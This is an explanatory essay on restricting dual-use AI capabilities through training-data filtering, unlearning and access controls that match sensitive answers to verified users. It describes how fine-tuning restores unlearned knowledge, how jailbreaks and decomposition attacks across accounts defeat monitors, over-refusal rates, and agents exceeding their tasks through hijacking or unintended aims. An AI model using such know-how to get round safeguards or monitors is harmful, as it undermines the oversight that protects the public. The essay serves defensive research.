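# Limiting What AI Systems Can Do Without Deleting What They Know

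## Knowledge, capability and access: the terms of the problem

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from very large collections of text that include material on viruses, toxic chemicals and software flaws. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A developer worried about harmful uses has two broad options. The developer can remove the knowledge, by filtering the training data or altering the model afterwards, or leave it in place and restrict who may use it, by screening requests and answers, checking users' identities, withholding tools or switching off parts of the network.

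The question has become practical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### One question about a virus

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. This is a good running example because a vaccine designer needs the answer, but it could also interest someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system.

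What happens when a user types the question depends on knowledge, capability and access, which are easy to confuse. Knowledge is what training has left in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Capability is the model's ability to perform a type of task, whether or not anyone allows it to. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe knowledge as typically localized information, such as a particular fact, and capability as something that emerges when many pieces of knowledge interact, possibly from different fields. A model may therefore contain every relevant fact about surface proteins and still be poor at planning an experiment with them. Barez and colleagues are more concerned that a harmful capability can emerge from individually harmless facts.

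Capability also depends on what is in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version even though they had not learned the material in training. *UnUnlearning* (2024) had already named this effect and concluded that content filters remain necessary even after perfect deletion. However, picking an answer out of an abstract is an easy task, and O'Brien and colleagues add that a model offers limited extra help when the user could have found and read the text themselves.

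Access, the remaining term, is what a deployment lets a given user obtain. A deployment is the model together with the filters, accounts and tools around it. With the same weights, it can give a certified virologist a full answer and refuse an anonymous user. Knowledge, capability and access can even be completely separate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use biology only when a trusted user is asking. The weights would then lack the knowledge, the model would be capable of using it, and the user's account would determine whether the model could reach the database.

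### The dual-use dilemma

The virology question is hard to police because nothing in its wording distinguishes a vaccine designer from an attacker. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asks and why. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma and distinguishes the two errors it produces: refusing a legitimate user (over-refusal) and answering a malicious one (under-refusal). A safety system that has only the text to go on risks one of these errors whether it refuses or answers.

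Even a flawless classifier cannot use the text alone to tell a legitimate user from a malicious one if both send the same sentence. Requiring a reason does not solve this, because the malicious user can easily invent one. Wybitul therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) as a separate problem, and looks for information that is hard to fake, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate.

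As models become more capable, both their benefits and their risks grow. Wybitul cites a 2025 study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists, which makes them more useful to a laboratory and more worrying if misused. Cybersecurity knowledge also has both benefits and risks. Defenders need detailed information about software flaws, and Barez and colleagues point out that a model without it might fail to recognize and avoid similar flaws in its own work.

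### Where a restriction can sit

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that limiting capability should be a goal separate from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They sort the available methods by the stage at which the developer intervenes, which gives three layers: training data, weights and the deployed system.

At the data layer, the developer filters, selects or generates the model's training text. A model trained without text about surface proteins should be able to provide little information about them. The developer must find nearly all the relevant documents, and if the capability survives anyway, must adjust the data and train the model again, which is expensive.

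At the weight layer, the developer changes the model itself. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, while unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer shows selected knowledge. Both methods can work from a sample of the unwanted material instead of a complete inventory, but further training can undo them.

The system layer operates while people use the model. It includes standing instructions to the model, safety classifiers (separate models that screen requests or answers and can block or reroute them), monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and rules about which data may reach which tool. These measures vary widely in strength. A classifier is probabilistic and will sometimes err, whereas a rule that denies the model a banking tool holds whatever text the model produces, as long as the rule covers every route to the tool.

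Siddiqui and colleagues devised the scheme for absolute prohibitions, which are themselves disputed, but its layers also show where a restriction that depends on the user can be applied. Filtering and ordinary unlearning affect every user alike. To treat the virologist differently from a stranger, a developer needs information about the person, which enters at the system layer. Some designs combine the layers by sorting knowledge into separable parts of the network during training, then choosing which parts to run for each account at deployment.

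### Suppression and removal

Two models may both fail to answer the virology question for different reasons. One may have had the capability suppressed, which means it is hidden but still in the weights, while the other may have had it removed, so that it can't easily be recovered. Siddiqui and colleagues class most current methods as suppression, including refusal training and everything at the system layer; data filtering and some forms of unlearning aim at removal, though the evidence that unlearning achieves it is contested.

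*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes safety training as building a refusal gate in front of capabilities that it leaves largely intact. The researchers also deleted the weights most involved in producing harmful text. The model then produced far less harmful output, even when its refusal was bypassed, but it could still reason about harm. Retraining it on harmful examples brought much of the output back, though some of the restored answers had the form of harmful content without any usable substance. Even deleting weights had therefore impaired the model's production of harmful answers more than its underlying knowledge.

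The word "cheaply" matters in the definition of removal because anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model anything. Knowledge counts as removed if recovering it doesn't take much less data and computing power than teaching the subject from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that increasing the resources needed for recovery is a worthwhile aim in itself, since most realistic adversaries have limited resources.

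Suppressing a capability without deleting it suits a developer who wants to restrict access, because authorized users can still use the capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that the internal organization of models makes it hard to remove a capability after training, and that developers who keep their weights private can also use classifiers. Classifiers stop being an option once the weights are no longer private.

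### Least privilege

Computer security has dealt with shared systems and unequally trusted users for half a century. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined the basic vocabulary: to authenticate is to verify who is making a request, and to authorize is to grant that party access. Access control, applied to a model, means letting a user, account or deployment use a capability only if authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, was still teaching to students four decades later. Least privilege is the one that matters most here: each program and each user should have only the permissions that the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. Three others recur in what follows. The default should be no access, every request should undergo a check, and where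 possible two separate keys should be necessary, so that no single breach of trust is enough. (The 1975 glossary also uses the word "capability", for an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access. That sense plays no part here.)

Under least privilege, the virologist's account would have virology switched on and the writing of software exploits switched off. The set of capabilities switched on for one user or deployment is called a capability profile. The analogy with older systems is imperfect. An operating system can attach a permission to a file because the file has a name and a boundary. But a capability is spread through a model's weights, so the system must determine whether a given answer counts as virology before it can check a permission.

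### Who the restriction has to hold against

The weakest attacker has query access, which means they can send prompts and read answers but cannot see or change the weights. Any customer has this access. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) include the same category in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three layers can hinder this attacker. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. But the research organization FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found some safeguards hardened and others quick and cheap to defeat, depending on the company and the type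 of risk. A person refused by one model can also try another.

An attacker who can fine-tune has more power. Many developers let customers retrain a model on their own data through an online service, and a fine-tuning attack uses a small amount of data to restore a restricted capability. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this attacker, who can only upload data and observe results, from one who can read and edit the weights. NIST (2025) classes both as model control. The distinction is useful because, when an attacker can only upload data, the developer still hosts the retrained model and can inspect the uploads and keep filtering the answers.

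Neither is possible against an attacker who holds the weights, either because the developer published them (making the model "open-weight") or because someone stole them. This attacker can retrain the model privately and discard every filter around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has already stripped safeguards from open-weight models and recovered access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. Developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Tests that use only prompts reveal little about this danger, as Che (2025) argues in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, so evaluators have to modify the model as an attacker would.

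A user who has passed the developer's checks can ask for something harmful without stealing the weights or using a jailbreak, because the developer has already relaxed the filters for approved users. Vetting reduces the number of people who can do this, and verifying their identities helps investigators trace misuse, but neither guarantees good conduct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, therefore combines restricted access with monitoring, and suggests that developers could tighten the limits on users who often set off the monitors.

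The other is an agent that exceeds its task. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. It may exceed its task because hostile text in a web page has hijacked it, because it pursues an aim that its developer did not intend, or because it makes a mistake. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, so that the system itself is a subject of access control. An agent connected to laboratory equipment can do things that a filter on the virology answer would not prevent.

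### How to judge a restriction

Robustness has to be stated separately for each kind of attacker, and the units differ. For attackers with query access, the *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, or gives a statistical lower bound on that cost if the search finds none. For attackers who retrain the model, researchers count training steps and tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Even a large number of steps can be quick to run. O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of about 10,000 steps in roughly 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Results also depend on who does the testing. *TamperBench* (2026) relays the observation that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers find that the best models resist several hundred. No such unit exists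 for an approved user or an agent, and the useful questions are how much either could access and how soon someone would notice.

Over-blocking is the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses or reroutes. It can look negligible when measured across all users. Wybitul cites one classifier system that wrongly refused around 0.5% of queries, and estimates that a crude rule requiring verification for everything related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. But that rule might affect most of a working virologist's questions in a day, so a rate within the affected profession is more informative than a rate across all customers.

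Cost includes computing power, staff time, delay and the burden on users. Filtering data adds to the cost of training, while classifiers add work to every request. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that some methods of tracking how information flows through a model can cost more than generating the answer.

Loss of general ability is damage to what the model can do outside the restricted subject. Unlike with over-blocking, users can't get the ability back by showing a certificate. The damage is most likely in neighboring fields, so a good test covers them. O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on ordinary high-school and college biology separately from 53 subjects outside biology. A filter around an unchanged model doesn't cause this loss, since an authorized virologist can still use the whole model. Developers who alter training or weights have to show that they have avoided it.

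## Deleting knowledge: data filtering and unlearning

If deletion worked perfectly, it would make access control unnecessary. If a model contained no virology, nobody would need to check who was asking it about viral surface proteins, and someone who stole the weights couldn't get any virology from them.

### Filtering the training data

Training collections run to hundreds of millions of documents, so the filtering has to be automatic. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues filtered more than 400 million documents in two stages. First, a text search looked for about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological threats. About 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small language model, trained as a classifier, then estimated how likely each flagged document was to concern the unwanted subject, and the researchers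 dropped those above a threshold. The two stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

An article on indoor farming may contain one sentence about salmonella, and a developer who filters whole documents must either discard the article or keep that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads the unwanted tokens, but training doesn't teach it to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces them. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forbidden subject and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve. For the same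 loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did.

### Changing a model that has already learned

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on enhanced pathogens, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as general biology.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set. Used alone it also wrecks unrelated abilities, as Barez and colleagues explain, so researchers usually add a second term that protects the retain set. Training then minimizes

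total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

where α sets how much weight the protected material gets.

Another method scrambles the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the representation at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector, so that later layers receive noise. For text from the retain set, training keeps the representation close to what it was. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from the model injecting this noise when it detects a harmful context, rather than from lost knowledge. If that is right, an RMU model still detects the subject and may still contain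 the facts.

### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Li and colleagues also supplied the test that most of this research uses, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity, and others on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The test is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough to publish. One question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist might need to know.

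A low score is evidence that a model lacks such facts, or at least does not produce them when asked. The test does not measure whether a model could plan an experiment or help someone who brings their own material. A model can also raise its score without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder, 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

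### Unlearned knowledge comes back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a seven-billion-parameter model whose score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on ten examples from outside the forget set brought the score back to 61.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Text on other subjects could hardly have taught the model the missing biology, so most of it must have been in the weights all along. Unlearning held up no better than training the model to refuse. A copy trained only to refuse such questions scored 27.9%, and rose to 57.0% after the same fine-tuning.

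Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, try to distinguish hidden facts from removed ones more carefully. Under their strict definition, an unlearning method has removed a fact only if the mutual information between the final weights and that fact is zero. For example, if the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the method has removed the answer only if the final weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been the other year.

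Nobody can directly measure how much information unlearning leaves in a large model's weights, so researchers approximated it. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made an eight-billion-parameter model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining facts give no clue to the test facts, any recovery has to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining, with all three unlearning methods.

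Two checks support this reading. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, it reached only 31.2% on the birthdays they held back, so the retraining taught it very little. In another model, they deliberately hid birthdays that they knew were still present, and retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. In one exception to the general pattern, the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, and two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Facts added late seem easier to erase, so tests on freshly taught facts can overstate how well an unlearning method works.

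Later work has not fixed the weaknesses of unlearning after training. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, a more robust relative of RMU that also scrambles internal representations, as their baseline. It quickly lost its effect even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might accidentally undo the safeguard. Rathi and Radford found that RMU weakens faster than filtering as models grow.

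### What filtered models withstand

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of the biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in subjects outside biology. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not change their scores on the threat questions.

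This is a large improvement on a weak baseline. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good training text, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that is a guess about attackers, and they admit that nobody yet understands how the effort of building a dangerous dataset relates to the dataset's effect. The experiment also favored the filter somewhat, because the researchers drew their list of blocked terms from the collection of papers that accompanies the benchmark. A filter for a less well-documented danger would probably match it less closely.

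Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies between studies. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on text with placeholders in place of medical tokens needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, but models trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The two teams used different subjects, baselines and measures, so their figures do not contradict each other, but it is hard to give a single number for the strength of filtering.

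Rathi and Radford also report a "7000×" slowdown, meaning that their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the slowdown was around 30×. Neither number measures the computing power an attack would need, because an attacker starts from a model that already understands language and only has to add the medical knowledge. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the researchers warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that the filter misses.

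Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got more modest results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin above chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code and mathematics did not drop significantly. But the filtered model still had two thirds of the measured knowledge, the unfiltered model had little to begin with, and the study did not test how easily fine-tuning or prompting would restore the rest.

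Some researchers have tried to make a model perform worse on a subject than if it had never seen the material. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into the last phase of training and found no convincing benefit; in many cases the false documents raised the models' scores. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success using gradient ascent, the unlearning method described above, during the original training, alternating it with normal training on filtered text. At one billion parameters, restoring the model's grasp of medical papers to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Fine-tuning quickly reverses gradient ascent applied to a finished model, so the timing may matter more than the method.

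Filtering is the only established method that still protects once the weights are public, because knowledge the model never acquired stays missing until somebody teaches it. It therefore matters most to developers who publish their weights. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such commercial filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had said precisely what it filtered, how much, or how it evaluated the result.

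### Why removing data does not bound what a model can output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that even training a new model without any documents on a dangerous subject would not guarantee what the model can output. The paper first contrasts models with databases. An administrator can delete a database entry because it has a location, but a fact in a trained model has no such location. The reliable way to remove a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning.

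Retraining removes particular documents, but the developer is worried about more general knowledge, such as how to make a toxic molecule. Models are useful because they generalize, combining patterns from many texts into answers that appear in none of them. Bogen and colleagues point out that the formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from a complete high-school chemistry course. If the developer removes only the papers on toxic molecules, the material needed to derive the formulas remains. Removing high-school chemistry as well would delete far more than intended, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between these two options.

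Their example, from copyright, is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people had photographed the character and shared their photos. This shows how hard it is to find every trace of a subject in training data, but it is weaker evidence that a model can reinvent something it has never seen, since the training data included pictures of Mickey.

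Barez and colleagues argue that a model may regain dangerous abilities by generalizing from what it still knows. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may find another route from the chemistry it retains, and one that has lost a set of security exploits may rebuild them from basic programming concepts. Filtering out those concepts too would make the model useless as a coding assistant.

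The experiments on filtering neither confirm nor refute this. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not work out the missing biology, which suggests that specific experimental findings are hard to derive from general knowledge, but those were small models answering questions of fact. Rathi and Radford did suppress a broad ability, and their models gave far fewer correct answers to open questions about health, but they did it by filtering out all of medicine, the overbroad choice that Bogen and colleagues describe. Deeb and Roger's test does not settle the question either, because it needs facts that are independent of one another, and a skill such as coding does not divide into such facts. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for precise facts that appear in few documents, and weakest for skills built from common knowledge, such as programming.

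Even if the model cannot derive the missing knowledge, a user can paste it into the prompt, or a search tool can fetch it. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this for simple questions with an open-book test. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely solved the problem, because it disrupted their handling of the subject wherever the information came from. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, none of their defenses held. The developer of a hosted model can refuse to offer fine-tuning, but if the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model and give it the missing information.

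How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. A user who can follow a document gains little from having a model read it, but Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has a recipe for a dangerous molecule and needs the model to explain its finer points. The open-book test does not measure this kind of help, and such a user gains more from a capable model than from a small experimental one.

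The final argument is that an answer that is harmless by itself, such as the details of a single reaction, may be the one piece a particular user was missing, and developers cannot anticipate this by changing the training data or weights. Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X", which they compare to a general-purpose computer that will not run one kind of program. They recommend that developers look at the whole system, including its filters, and that regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

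This argument shows that neither deletion nor access control can provide a guarantee. It does not show that filtering is useless, since a partial safeguard can still make misuse harder.

### Safeguards that depend on the deleted knowledge

Deletion can also weaken a model's other defenses. Barez and colleagues write that keeping a model safe may require some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove, since a model has to recognize a dangerous request to refuse it. Research on offensive language supports this concern. Several teams have found that models trained on less toxic text are harder to steer away from toxicity.

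Results for technical knowledge are better than this suggests. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The models trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. The researchers think the task is easy because the model only has to recognize unfamiliar material. O'Brien and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, which is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency like rudeness almost anywhere.

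But the worry remains, because models trained on filtered documents learned the refusal task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. All the filtered models also had trouble distinguishing two branches of medicine, neurology and infectious disease. Such a model can refuse questions about a whole field, but it has little basis for answering a vaccine designer's routine question while refusing a dangerous one.

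### The costs of deletion

The most important drawback of deletion is that it treats every user alike, so the virologist gets no better answer than a stranger, even with a certificate. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that a rival technique can yield two models, one of which keeps the dual-use capability for trusted users. A developer who relies on filtering has to arrange this separately. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users, and they estimate that a developer could teach the filtered model the missing material without starting from scratch. An attacker could in principle do the same, but at much greater expense.

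Imperfect labels are another problem. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford built still disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added artificial mistakes, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then performs somewhat worse on everything else. Better classifiers help only if the developer can tell which ones are better. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues took the classifier that scored highest on artificial test documents and added it as a second check, but it did not improve the filter. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Filtering is also difficult because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026)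 observes, hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so no list of words will separate them.

Finally, the developer has to decide what to exclude before training and cannot easily change that decision later. If a technique that seemed harmless turns out to be dangerous, or a forbidden topic turns out to be needed for vaccine research, the thorough remedy is to relabel the data and train a new model. Bogen and colleagues say retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive. Such corrections are likely, since Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds of adjustment before they can say precisely what a model should not know. Developers can change a classifier that sits outside the model without changing the model's weights.

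*Mark, Don't Erase* tries to avoid these drawbacks by leaving the hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before them. Further training then teaches the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The same model could then answer the virologist and refuse the stranger, provided the developer controls who can use the marker. The main objection to such methods, which Chen and colleagues had already raised, is that the model still learns the harmful material, so a jailbreak may draw it out.

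## A proposal to match sensitive answers to verified users

A developer can also control how people use a model without changing its training data or weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users work with the model through a website or programming interface, so they never have a copy they could retrain or strip of its safeguards. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

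The argument starts from the fact that a developer can either publish a model as a file or host it as a tool for others to use. Holding back parts of a published file does not separate good uses from bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might give offensive replies, published it without the code that produces text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest got no text. A developer who hosts a model can limit the number of queries, close an account or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

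Shevlane distinguishes controls built into the software from controls in the procedure for using it. To keep people from using a model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. OpenAI had procedural rules for GPT-3, an early hosted language model, allowing some uses, banning others such as spam, and deciding the rest case by case. Those decisions mostly concerned what a customer planned to build. In 2025, Wybitul proposed a framework for making a decision about each answer instead.

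### From categories to permissions

Wybitul designed the framework but did not build or test it, and acknowledges that the methods for sorting answers into risk categories have not been empirically validated for this use.

The developer first works with experts to divide sensitive knowledge by field and level of risk. They could start from biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with an organism. But these levels rate whole organisms, so the experts have to break the knowledge about an organism into parts, such as how to obtain it, grow it and purify it, and how to run the specialized equipment. They estimate how often each part is used for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul finds some encouragement in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. Cybersecurity may be harder to divide.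 *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sorting requests by topic is too simple for this field, and proposes rating each request on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defense.

Next, the developer decides what a user must prove to open each category. For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests a commercial identity check, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user, or an institutional system such as ORCID, a register of researchers. These checks mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. For high risks, the user would need an existing professional certificate, such as a government permit to handle dangerous pathogens. (OpenAI and Anthropic now run verification programs for security professionals.)

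The system then classifies the model's answer rather than the user's question. The wording of the question matters less this way, since a restricted protocol falls into the same category whatever story the user told to get it. The drawback is delay. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that a filter on answers must either hold the text until it has been checked or let the user see an opening that cannot be taken back.

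Wybitul considers three ways to do the classification. A developer could train a separate model for each level of authorization. This is robust because the public version lacks the restricted knowledge, but it could mean maintaining dozens of models. A safety classifier outside the model is the most practical choice, but developers often make it less capable than the model to save time, and attackers can exploit the difference. The third option, which is new, uses a training method called gradient routing to concentrate each category of knowledge in a small module of the network. If the virology module activates, for example, the system checks the user's permissions. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. This option was purely theoretical in 2025. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has since tested removable modules.

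Finally, the system compares the category of the answer with the user's credentials. If they match, it releases the answer. If they don't match and the classifier is confident, it refuses and tells the user which verification is missing. In borderline cases, it might let the model finish, log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

For example, three people might each ask about two categories from Wybitul's illustration: protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, which carry a moderate risk, and viral surface proteins, which carry a high risk.

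| User | CRISPR protocols (identity check required) | Viral surface proteins (biosafety certificate required) |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Refusal, with an offer to verify identity | Refusal, with a note that a certificate is necessary |
| Student with a verified identity | Answer | Refusal, with a note that a certificate is necessary |
| Virologist with a verified identity and a certificate | Answer | Answer |

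All three can still ask about basic biology, which needs no check. The virologist's certificate gives her access only to the categories it matches, in keeping with least privilege. It shows who she is and what she can handle safely, but not why she is asking. The dual-use dilemma involves both identity and purpose, and the framework has much better evidence of identity.

### Why Wybitul expects fewer errors

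To reduce wrong refusals, the developer can require verification only for requests that it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, and adds that safety need not suffer if the checks are strong enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That condition is important because verified users receive answers that nobody received before.

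Reducing harmful answers is more burdensome, because the developer has to put some freely available answers behind a check. Wybitul accepts that the present arrangement may remain the best default in many fields, but argues for checks in pathogen biology. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule there would affect only 0.85% of queries, based on a keyword search of one million conversations with Claude, grouped by topic. The search added up the shares of topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus" or "genom". A similar search for all of biology gave 2.98%. The conversations came from the free and Pro versions of the service, so the sample would miss, for example, a pharmaceutical company that reaches the model through its own software. Wybitul recommends partial rollouts to measure the real burden before a full launch.

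### When a harmful task arrives in pieces

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a task that the model would refuse into questions that each look innocent, then combines the answers. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued on theoretical grounds that filtering cannot rule out such attacks without severely limiting the model's usefulness. They recommended treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

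Wybitul's framework follows that advice. Many innocent-looking questions about a dangerous virus fall in the gray zone, and current systems tend to answer them. Under the framework, the system refuses them by default, so an attacker needs a credential instead of a clever prompt. Where experts have drawn the categories well, this clearly improves on a filter that looks only for obviously harmful requests.

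The proposal does not help with pieces of a harmful task that fall outside every category. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of attackers who sought remote jobs under fake identities and asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. No sensible list of restricted knowledge would include cover letters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the more general point that nobody can know every harmful intention in advance, so nobody can specify them all to a monitor. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into concepts that are all indispensable for harmless work. The developer could widen the categories to cover such pieces, but would then be demanding identification for ordinary questions.

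Attackers can also spread the pieces of a task over several accounts, a problem Sun and colleagues studied. They built 91 cybersecurity tasks that language models refuse as a whole but that together break down into 365 permissible pieces. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A monitor passed their test if it stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of those harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested passed. In the main test, the best practical monitor that stayed within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

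Sun and colleagues gave one monitor perfect information about which piece each request would supply, but it could stop every attack only by refusing about 22% of the harmless requests for those pieces. A hypothetical monitor that also knew who would combine the answers could stop every attack without refusing anyone else, so the missing information was about people. In their theoretical results, if harmless requests come from stable, recognizable groups of accounts, a monitor can stop all attackers who try only once by refusing about 0.8% of those requests. If harmless requests also come from new accounts, it must refuse 17.5%. Even with stable groups, about 37% of attacks get through if attackers try a second time.

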